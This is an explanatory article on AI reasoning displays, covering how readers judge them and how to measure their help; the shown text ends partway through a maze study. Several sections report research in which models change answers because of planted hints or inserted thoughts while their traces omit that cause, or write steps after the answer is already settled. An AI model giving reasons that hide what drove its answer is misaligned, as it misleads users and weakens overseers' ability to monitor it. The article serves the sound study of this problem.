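# AI reasoning displays and reliability: why convincing steps can accompany wrong answers

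## What a reasoning display shows, and what it leaves open

Many AI tools show an account of their reasoning next to the answer. For example, a chatbot lists the steps behind a sum, a coding assistant describes its search for a bug, or a hospital program shows the arithmetic behind a dose. A *reasoning display* is whatever the interface presents as the tool's reasoning. It can be a *reasoning trace*, which a language model generates before its answer, usually as steps of thought. It can also be a *trace summary*, a shorter rewriting that users see instead of the trace, or an *after-the-fact explanation*, a justification that a model generates after the answer. Readers often take such text as evidence that the answer is right. Researchers have tested how good that evidence is and also whether people who see it make better decisions, which is a separate question.

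An invented case shows the difficulty. A hospital tool estimates a patient's kidney function to set the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. The patient is a man of 70 whose blood contains 2.0 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. The tool uses a standard formula, Cockcroft–Gault, which for men is

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine)

and which estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. The chart gives the man's weight as 176 lb. The tool takes the number as kilograms, and its display reads:

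> The patient is 70 years old, weighs 176 kg, and has a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL.
> (140 − 70) × 176 / (72 × 2.0) = 85.6 mL/min.
> Kidney function is adequate, so the patient should get the full dose.

The man weighs 80 kg. At that weight the formula gives 38.9 mL/min, and the label for this drug, also invented, calls for a reduced dose below 60. Anyone who repeats the displayed calculation will still get 85.6. The formula and arithmetic are correct, and the advice follows from the result. The mistake is in a premise, and nothing on the screen marks it. A reader would have to check the chart or have seen the patient to find it.

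### Correct, valid, faithful, plausible

An answer is *correct* if it matches the truth, and here the full dose does not. Steps are *valid* if they follow from one another and from true premises. (Logicians call such reasoning "sound" and use "valid" only to mean that the steps follow.) The tool's steps follow from one another but start from a false weight, so they are not valid in this sense. A display is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the answer. If the tool ran the calculation on the screen, its display is faithful even though the calculation uses the wrong weight. A display is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, which depends partly on who is reading. A pharmacist working from the screen may not notice anything odd about 176 kg, but the nurse who helped the man out of bed probably would.

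So the kidney display is faithful and plausible, while its steps are invalid and its answer is incorrect. Small changes to the story produce each property without the other three:

| What the tool does | Correct answer | Valid steps | Faithful display | Plausible display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the dose by a fixed rule for everyone over 65, but displays "age 70, therefore weight 70, therefore reduce" | yes | no | no | no |
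| Displays the right calculation, ending in 38.9 mL/min, but advises the full dose because a software fault substitutes the default | no | yes | no | no |
| Reads the weight as 1,760 kg, computes an absurd 856 mL/min, and displays exactly that | no | no | yes | no |
| Advises the full dose because most patients in its records got it, but displays the 176 kg calculation as its grounds | no | no | no | yes |

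The four properties are not fully independent. If valid steps lead all the way to the answer, the answer must be correct, so the tool that displays 38.9 can give wrong advice only if that advice doesn't follow from its last step. But a correct answer can also come from faulty steps. If the original tool had also misread the creatinine as 4.4 mg/dL, the two errors would have cancelled, since 176/4.4 equals 80/2.0, and the screen would have shown 38.9 and the right dose. Plausibility is the only property a reader can judge just by reading. Checking the others requires the chart, a second calculation, or evidence about what happened inside the tool.

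### Why models write a trace at all

The kidney tool could be an ordinary calculator. A language model's steps are generated text, which raises the further question of how that text relates to the answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far, including its own output. Call the question *q*, the reasoning trace *r* and the answer *a*. A model that answers directly draws *a* from the probability distribution p(*a* | *q*). A model that reasons first draws *r* from p(*r* | *q*) and then draws *a* from p(*a* | *q*, *r*). The trace is now part of the model's input, so it can change the answer. People call this text a *chain of thought*. Users first got it by asking a model to work step by step, and developers now train models to produce it unasked. OpenAI, for instance, says it trains its GPT-5 reasoning models to produce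 a long internal chain of thought before they respond, using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others.

The gain in accuracy has a fairly simple explanation. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that a model answering in one pass has to get everything right on the first try, with no scratch work and no change of approach halfway. The guide's example is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The sample trace divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. The model cannot easily get to 21 without first finding 147. Once 147 is written down, the model can look back at it, and the next division is a small step. Without the trace, the model would have to do the whole chain inside the computation for the first token of its answer. Each token comes with a roughly fixed amount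 of computation, so a longer trace also gives the model more computation to work with.

A model can use reasoning that no one sees. Anthropic's newer models return no thinking text by default, but Anthropic still charges for the thinking tokens because the model still uses them. The hidden part of a response can be much larger than the visible part. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a request to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0 uses 1,525 tokens, of which 886 are thinking tokens.

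A trace is therefore first of all text that the model uses to reach an answer, and it becomes a display only when somebody decides to show it. It can help the model answer without being a good display. The expression p(*a* | *q*, *r*) still contains *q*, so the answer can depend on features of the question that the trace never mentions, and experiments have found that this happens. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also cite demonstrations that a trace can lead to correct answers even when it means nothing to a human reader.

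### The forms that readers meet

A full trace is long and tends to wander through attempts, checks and abandoned ideas. A summary is shorter and tidier, but the model that gave the answer may not have written it. In Anthropic's products, a second model summarises the trace. This extra step can leave out content, though Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas.

A summary of a model's reasoning can read like the reasoning itself. Google Cloud's sample for the quadratic equation is in the first person and sounds like someone thinking aloud, with lines such as "My gut tells me to try factoring". In a sample from OpenAI's guide about the capital of France, the summary describes Paris as a well-known fact, then includes the remark that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The answer that follows is "The capital of France is Paris". The case is trivial and the answer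 is correct, but the summary gives no grounds for it beyond its being well known. The rest of the summary is mostly about style, and the answer matches the stated aim of being brief and direct but not the idea of adding charm.

An after-the-fact explanation is written after the answer and argues for it. A different model can write the explanation. Palod and colleagues studied this form by taking answers from one model, DeepSeek R1, and having another, DeepSeek V3, write the justifications. Such an explanation can be valid and teach the reader a great deal, but it cannot have helped produce the answer. Worked steps in an ordinary chatbot reply are similar when the model has reasoned beforehand, because the model has often settled on the answer in its reasoning trace before the reply begins.

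Interfaces can present the same reasoning text in different ways. Some stream it as the system generates it, so the reader seems to watch the work being done. Others put it in a panel that stays closed until the user clicks. The order in which readers see the reasoning and the answer also matters. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) built one interface that showed a full trace and kept the answer behind a button, and another that showed a summary together with the answer. Users of the first can form a view before seeing the answer, while users of the second already know the answer when they read the steps, if they read them at all.

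### What the main products show in late 2026

The large hosted models do not show users the raw trace. Anthropic gives developers using Claude through its programming interface (API) a choice between a summary and an empty field, and no setting returns the original text. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. Several recent models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. People who use the Claude app see a timer while the model works, and then an expandable "Thinking" section above the response. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for the app, that section holds a summary. It occasionally stops with a notice that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in the thinking as potentially risky.

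OpenAI likewise does not expose raw reasoning tokens through its API. Developers get a summary only if they request one. Fernandes and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that ChatGPT typically shows the reasoning in a drop-down that users can expand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in its late October edition, notes that a response may begin while the model is still thinking, with more detail to follow.

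Google's default display depends on the product. Developers who call Gemini get only the final output unless they switch on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking* (May 2026 edition). In Agent Studio, the console where Google's cloud customers try out prompts, the summaries are on by default and appear in an expandable "Thoughts" panel. Google Cloud describes this panel as a view of the "full thinking process" but later on the same page defines thought summaries as "abbreviated output". The second description is accurate, and a customer who had read only the first would think the panel showed the trace itself.

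Full traces are available mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek R1 is the usual example, and Palod and colleagues chose it for their experiment because its intermediate tokens are accessible. The other example is OpenAI's open-weight family, gpt-oss, though sources disagree about whether it shows users its full traces. Palod and colleagues write that it shows "commentary" text distinct from the real intermediate tokens. But in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host the model to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it. OpenAI adds that its own hosted models won't offer this for now. Fernandes and colleagues chose gpt-oss-20b because it exposes complete traces. It seems safe to count gpt-oss among the models whose traces users can read, although a particular interface may still hide them.

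Most people will use these models through software whose developer decides what to display. For example, two clinics could buy tools that run on the same model. One tool might show the model supplier's summary of its reasoning, while the other might show an explanation that the developer's prompt requested after the model had answered. Both would appear as fluent numbered steps, and a doctor could not tell from the wording which kind they were reading.

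### The case for showing reasoning

The kidney example shows why displays can still be useful. Without the display, the screen reads only "give the full dose". The display adds the words "weight 176 kg", so anyone holding the chart can catch the error in seconds. Companies recommend this sort of use. Google advises developers to read thought summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts, and Anthropic tells users that reviewing the summary can help them verify how Claude reached its conclusion. A developer investigating a known failure has an advantage because they already know the answer is wrong. An ordinary reader does not, and in several experiments displays have led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

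A reasoning display can also help people appeal decisions. Suppose a program refuses a woman a housing benefit, and its display states that her income is above the limit. She sees that the figure comes from a year when she still had a job, so she can contest it. Without the display, she would have had to guess the reason for the refusal. This use depends heavily on faithfulness. If the program actually refused her because of her postcode, she could correct the income figure and still be refused.

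When a reasoning display is used for teaching, the steps must be valid, but they need not show how the model reached its answer. A student who reads the steps for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can use the same method on any other pair of numbers, even if the model already had the answer, 21, and wrote the steps afterwards. But a student who learns an invalid step will repeat it on other problems.

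## How to measure whether a display helps its reader

Asking readers how much they trust a tool cannot establish whether its reasoning display helps them, though it is the easiest test to run. Trust is an attitude towards a whole system, which is different from the act of accepting or rejecting one answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice. A nurse who is short of time may follow a program she distrusts, and a doctor who generally trusts it may overrule it for a patient he knows well.

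Ratings and behaviour are somewhat related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. But the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a stronger correlation wouldn't distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to separate the two. They note that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not they rely on it well.

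### The four possible outcomes

A researcher who wants to know whether a display helps has to know which answers were correct and what the reader did with each. Suppose that an AI gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and a reader accepts some and rejects the rest:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is correct | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| AI's answer is incorrect | 4 | 6 | 10 |

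The *right-acceptance rate*, H (for "hits"), is the share of correct answers that the reader accepts, here 63/90 or 70%. The *wrong-acceptance rate*, F (for "false alarms"), is the share of incorrect answers that the reader accepts, here 4/10 or 40%. Palod and colleagues report these rates as "correct judgment" and "misjudgment".

They also report *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This reader accepted 67 answers, 4 of them wrong, so false trust is 6%. If p is the AI's accuracy, then

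false trust = (1 − p)F / (pH + (1 − p)F)

False trust is useful to anyone who wants to know how often an accepted answer will turn out wrong, but it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the reader's judgment. With the same H and F, false trust would be 36% if the AI were right half the time, and 57% if it were right 30% of the time. A reader can also get a low figure by rejecting nearly everything. Someone who accepts only one answer in a hundred has false trust of zero if that answer is correct.

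The accuracy of the reader's judgments combines the correct answers accepted and the incorrect answers rejected:

judgment accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

For the reader in the table, this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69. If there are only two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, it is also the accuracy of the final decisions, because rejecting the wrong option leaves the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong dose still has to find the right one, so her decisions may be less accurate than her judgments. The formula also weights both kinds of mistake equally, though in the kidney example accepting the wrong dose could do far more harm than needlessly rechecking a right one.

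### Why a persuasive display can look helpful

Suppose that a display makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The rise in H adds 0.10 × p to judgment accuracy, and the rise in F takes away 0.10 × (1 − p). The net change is

0.10 × p − 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.10 × (2p − 1)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points. At 50% it stays the same, and at 30% it falls by 4 points. Readers behave the same way in all three cases, and the gap between H and F does not change.

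Schoeffer and colleagues point out that accuracy can improve only because people accept more of what the AI recommends. In their example, the AI gets 7 out of 10 answers right. A reader who accepts all ten scores 70%, and one who rejects all ten scores 30%. A reader who accepts seven could score anywhere from 40%, if she accepts all three wrong answers and four correct ones, to 100%, if she accepts only the correct ones.

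Two studies of the same display can therefore seem to contradict each other. If one team tests it with an AI that is right 90% of the time, it might report a gain of 8 points, while a team that makes half the answers wrong might report no effect. Readers might attribute the difference to the participants or the subject matter, even though both teams saw the same change in behaviour. The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) are also easy to misread. Explanations raised what the paper calls appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

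The display in the example raises the reader's score in the table from 69% to 77%, but this gain does not depend on what the steps contain. Accepting every answer unread would give 90%. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when it is less accurate. The display would also keep persuading people on topics where the tool is usually wrong.

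### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates telling right from wrong from a general readiness to accept. Suppose that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how right it looks. Correct answers look better on average, but the impressions vary, so on a graph they form two overlapping bell curves. The simplest version of the model assumes that the curves are equally wide. The reader accepts every answer whose impression passes some threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. *Acceptance bias*, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the peaks:

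d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies this model to people working with automatic classifiers. There, a d′ of 0 means that the person or machine cannot tell signal from noise at all. Berger and colleagues apply both formulas to AI advice. A person with a negative c leans towards accepting, and one with a positive c leans towards rejecting.

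Here is the reader from the table again, with three invented displays that each change her behaviour in a different way:

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy at p = 0.9 | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| Persuasive display | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 77% | 65% | 59% |
| Off-putting display | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 | 61% | 65% | 67% |
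| Informative display | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 79% | 75% | 73% |

The persuasive display triples the acceptance bias and barely changes discrimination. The small rise in d′ occurs because 10 points near the end of the scale are a longer step on the bell curve than 10 points near the middle. The off-putting display makes the reader more sceptical of everything, which helps only if the AI is usually wrong. The informative display helps at every level of AI accuracy.

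When the AI is right 90% of the time, the persuasive and informative displays differ by only 2 points in accuracy, even though readers accept half of the wrong answers with the persuasive display and 30% with the informative one. When the AI is right half the time, the difference is 10 points. At p = 0.5 the accuracy formula reduces to ½ + (H − F)/2, so accuracy depends only on the gap between H and F. This is a good reason to test displays on a set in which half the answers are wrong, as Palod and colleagues did. They warn that when a model is nearly perfect, every display seems to work well.

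A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z, and readers often reach those rates in a short test. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Someone who accepts four correct answers out of four then gets 4.5/5, or 90%. With so few answers, the correction changes the result considerably, so a d′ for one person is usually rough.

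### Confidence

Readers also vary in how confident they are in their judgments, and they may use that confidence to decide whether to open the chart and check. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader judges three answers with 90%, 80% and 70% confidence, and gets only the last one wrong. Her average confidence is 80% and her accuracy is 67%, so she is overconfident by 13 percentage points.

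The *Brier score* looks at each judgment separately. It takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages the squares:

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.18

Lower scores are better. Fernandes and colleagues, who used the score in their experiment, note that a person who always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25.

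Another reader gets the same results but is 67% confident every time. His average confidence matches his accuracy, so by that test his calibration is perfect. But his Brier score, 0.22, is worse than the overconfident reader's because his confidence is the same whether he is right or wrong. Fernandes and colleagues measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by subtracting average confidence on wrong items from average confidence on right ones. The difference is 15 points for her and zero for him. If both rechecked the judgment they felt least sure of, only she would be certain to find the mistake.

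### Whether person and AI do better together

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, define *complementary performance* as a person and an AI together doing better than either would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the pair do better than the AI. If the AI alone is right 70% of the time, the person alone 80%, and the two together 75%, the pair meets the second definition but not the first, because the person would have done better without the AI.

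In a two-option task, readers beat the AI alone only if they catch more wrong answers than they throw out right ones:

(1 − p)(1 − F) > p(1 − H)

This is hard to achieve when the AI is accurate. With the informative display and p = 0.9, the reader catches 7 of the 10 wrong answers in every hundred but also rejects 18 of the 90 right ones, so her accuracy is 79%. To beat the AI's 90% with the same F, she would need an H above about 92%. A display can therefore improve discrimination a lot and still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) concludes that explanations have rarely produced complementary performance.

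Ma and colleagues add that the reader's own chance of being right matters as much as the AI's. Doubting an unsure AI is a mistake if the reader is even less likely to be right about the case.

### Measures that start from the reader's own answer

H and F give readers credit for accepting a right answer that they would have given anyway. They also charge readers with wrong answers that they would have reached without help. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures of appropriate reliance that leave both cases out. The reader answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The definitions, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, are:

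- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases in which the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the reader's final answer is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases in which the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the reader's final answer is still right.

Suppose that a reader works through 100 two-option cases and changes her mind only when the AI disagrees with her:

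| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 45 | 45 |
| wrong | right | 25 | 10 |
| right | wrong | 15 | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | 15 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 10/25, or 40%, and her RSR is 12/15, or 80%. She ends with 67 right answers, more than her own 60 but fewer than the AI's 70.

Over all 100 cases, she accepts 55 of the AI's 70 right answers and 18 of its 30 wrong ones, so H is 79% and F is 60%. If only the disagreements count, H is 40% and F is 20%. Discrimination barely changes, with d′ at 0.54 on the full count and 0.59 on the disagreements. But c goes from −0.52 to +0.55, so the same reader looks eager to accept advice on the full count and reluctant on the disagreements. Berger and colleagues count only disagreements, which affects how to interpret their finding that people take too little AI advice.

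RAIR and RSR also need to be reported together. On the disagreements, RAIR equals H and RSR equals 1 − F. A display that raises RAIR but lowers RSR may therefore only be making people more willing to accept the AI's answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this kind of pattern for example-based explanations.

Researchers have not agreed on one approach. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the older count of all accepted and rejected advice, ten that used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two that measured whether the AI's influence did good or harm. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 of the 22 studies, and it is the one that a display can improve just by being persuasive.

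### What a study's design allows it to show

The AI's error rate affects the estimate of F as well as the accuracy figure. If a reader judges 20 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, she sees only two wrong ones, which is very little evidence for estimating F. Adding errors solves this problem but makes the test less like ordinary use. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on a highly capable AI and too little on a weaker one, so an F from a test with many errors may not carry over to a tool that seldom fails. Researchers should report H and F separately, whatever error rate they choose. Anyone can then put a different p into the formula, though the result holds only if readers would behave the same way at that p.

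Asking readers to answer before they see the AI's advice shows what the advice changed, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did this. But people may cling to an answer they have already given, and in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgment before the AI's answer appears. If the advice is there from the start, researchers can only estimate its influence by comparing groups.

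Researchers also choose whether readers can check the answers. Palod and colleagues deliberately made checking hard. They took problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes and recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but probably could not solve the problems. They reasoned that a person who can solve the problem doesn't need the display. This design isolates the effect of the text, but the result applies to readers who also can't easily check the answers. We learn less from it about a pharmacist with the patient's chart open, who might use the display to find the one number worth checking.

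Pay matters because participants with nothing at stake can finish sooner by accepting everything. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, on top of a fixed $3. Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus to participants who correctly estimated their own score, which rewards accurate self-assessment more than correct answers. Even good incentives do not give crowd workers a clinician's expertise, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review used lay participants.

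Finally, the measured benefit of a display depends on the comparison group. Suppose people get 60% of cases right unaided, 72% when they see the AI's answer, and 72% when they also see its reasoning. People who see the reasoning score 12 points higher than people without AI, but no higher than people who see only the answer. Palod and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues both used an answer-only group, which is the right comparison for judging a display. Neither had a group that worked without AI, so their experiments cannot show whether people did better with the tool than they would have alone.

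## How a wrong answer can come with convincing steps

Readers can detect a wrong answer from its steps only if the mistake shows in them, and often it doesn't. In the kidney-dose example, the mistake was a weight in the wrong unit, and every later line followed from it. A language model can also make a mistake partway through, give an answer that its own trace doesn't support, or leave out something that influenced its answer. A summary can then omit signs of a problem that were in the trace.

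### Good arithmetic on a guessed number

Counting shows the problem clearly because the right answer is indisputable. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Half the models began to miscount at around 50 items or fewer. Dai and Fan then read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer.

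In 56 of the traces, the model applied a correct rule to a number it had guessed. For example, it stated that a comma-separated list has one more item than it has commas, guessed the number of commas and added one. In another 247 traces, the model counted item by item, but it was counting a list that it was writing itself, and it reported where that list stopped. One model reached 1,000 before it noted that it still had to count the actual string. A long numbered list looks like careful work, and a reader would have to check it against the question to see that it counts the wrong thing.

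### Wrong steps and missing steps

In 95 more of these traces, the model counted the right string but made a mistake. It typically split the string into blocks, handled the full blocks correctly and got the size of the last, partial block wrong. A reader could find that mistake by checking each line, but a trace that leaves out the work is harder to check. One model that could usually count to 119 got a string of 37 items and answered 36. Its trace contained no counting, although it included the assurance "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count".

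A wrong step does not always produce a wrong answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by putting mistakes into traces. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplies the two and correctly gets 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, although the right answer was slightly nearer to 6%.

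On this question, the model followed the planted mistake. On algebra problems like this one, planting a mistake changed the answer roughly half the time, averaged over the mistake's position in the trace. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer only about 7% of the time, because the model mostly reached the same answer whatever the trace contained.

Mistakes that models make unprompted also often have no effect on the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a trace feed into which others, and finds that about 89% of the erroneous steps did not feed into the final answer. This makes sense because long traces contain many abandoned attempts. Finding an error in a trace therefore does not by itself show that the answer is wrong.

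### Answers that the steps do not support

Sometimes the steps are correct but the answer doesn't follow from them. In an illustration from *TrAC* (2026), a trace divides both sides of an equation by 3 and gets x − 2 = 8, so x must be 10, but the model returns 8. Because 8 appears in the trace, someone skimming for a match between the steps and the answer would find one. To catch such errors, the paper proposes appending "The final answer is" to the finished trace and letting the model complete it. In the illustration, the model then gives 10, and the mismatch with its original answer of 8 exposes the error.

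*Beg to Differ* (2025) separates whether the answer is correct from whether the trace supports it. A wrong answer without support is easier to catch, since the reader only has to compare the last step with the answer. Such answers can also be common. In 434 of Dai and Fan's 697 wrong traces, or 62%, nobody could have derived the model's answer from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces stopped early or contradicted the answer. Others started from a number and then "confirmed" it. Counting long strings is an unusual task, so the 62% is weak evidence about how often this happens with a tax question or a diagnosis. For some models the stored text was a summary, so the figure describes what a reader could see.

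The model's answer may also be fixed long before the steps end. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting traces short and asking for the answer immediately. The answers with the full trace and with no trace differed less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looks for the same thing inside the model. It compares the written steps with an internal signal of which answer the model favours, and examines about 168,000 steps where the two do not match. In 58% of these mismatches (37.4% to 75.4%, depending on the model), the model had already settled on an answer but was still writing plausible intermediate steps. Replacing the text of those steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps reduced it more. The percentages cover only the mismatches, not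 all steps, but they fit the results from cutting traces short. Some of the steps a reader sees may therefore have played no part in reaching the answer.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

Checking the steps is no help if the text omits what actually produced the answer. Researchers test for omissions by planting a cause and then looking for it in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

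1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. Suppose it picks B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, say C. One of Young's hints claims that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint. Researchers can run the test without seeing the model's inner workings because they already know what changed between the two runs.

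Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and found that models' answers followed the cues but their stated reasoning left them out. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that the hint that had changed the answer appeared in only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek R1's.

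Young's rates are higher. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. Since the hints always pointed to a wrong option, the other 3,115 cases are nearly all wrong answers whose traces do not reveal where they came from. (A few may be right, because the answer key itself contains errors.)

The table gives results for eight of the models. The first two columns use different methods for deciding whether a trace acknowledges the hint. One uses Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and the other uses keyword rules, with a panel of three other models for unclear cases. The last two columns count keywords only.

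| Model | Trace acknowledges hint (Claude judge) | Trace acknowledges hint (rules and panel) | Keywords in trace | Keywords in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
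| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The results depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the Claude judge and first by the rules and panel. DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% here, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and changes to the model could all have contributed. I would not read any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model. Under every method, each model in the study omitted the hint from some traces.

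How often traces acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. By the Claude judge, they acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. This is a problem for ordinary users, who often include their own guess in a question and are less likely to include a leaked answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the position and delivery of a cue also affect whether the trace mentions it.

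In the last two columns, averaged over all 12 models, keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the replies that follow them. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short reply leaves most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the worked steps in the reply will usually miss a cause they would have seen in the trace.

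Researchers can also influence an answer by adding text to the reasoning trace itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts thoughts such as a reason to avoid naming Einstein when the answer would normally include him. As the title indicates, the inserted text affected the output, but the models did not disclose its influence.

The newest models Young tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and all have open weights. The large hosted models of late 2026 may do better or worse, but outsiders cannot easily test them this way because their makers do not release the full traces.

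### What a summary can lose

A doubt in the trace helps the reader only if the display shows it. Suppose a model gets 12 by one method and 15 by another, cannot tell which is right, and goes with 12. A summary might read "Calculated the total as 12". That would be accurate but would leave out the doubt, so the reader would have no reason to check further.

The closest measurement is for summaries of conversations, not of traces. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) studied dialogues in which it was still unclear what the user wanted, and found that 62.5% of the summaries presented the user's intent as settled. A model that summarises a trace has a similar task, since it must shorten a text full of provisional statements, but the rate could be quite different.

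*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares 33 full traces with their displayed summaries and describes one summary that covered only the formatting of the answer and none of the mathematics. This shows that such omissions happen, but the sample is too small to usefully estimate how often.

Palod and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to summarise the traces in their experiment. Their results therefore concern that model's summaries, and a different summariser might keep more or fewer of the doubts.

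### Traces that work without making sense

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether, when writing out steps makes a model more accurate, the steps are doing what they appear to do. They needed traces that a program could check line by line, so they used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search algorithm called A*. As A* looks for a path, it logs each cell it considers and the length of the path to that cell. This log served as the reasoning trace.

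The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model was trained on only the mazes and their correct paths. Another also got the log for each maze. A third got the correct path but a log from a different maze, so the log had the right format but was unrelated to the problem.

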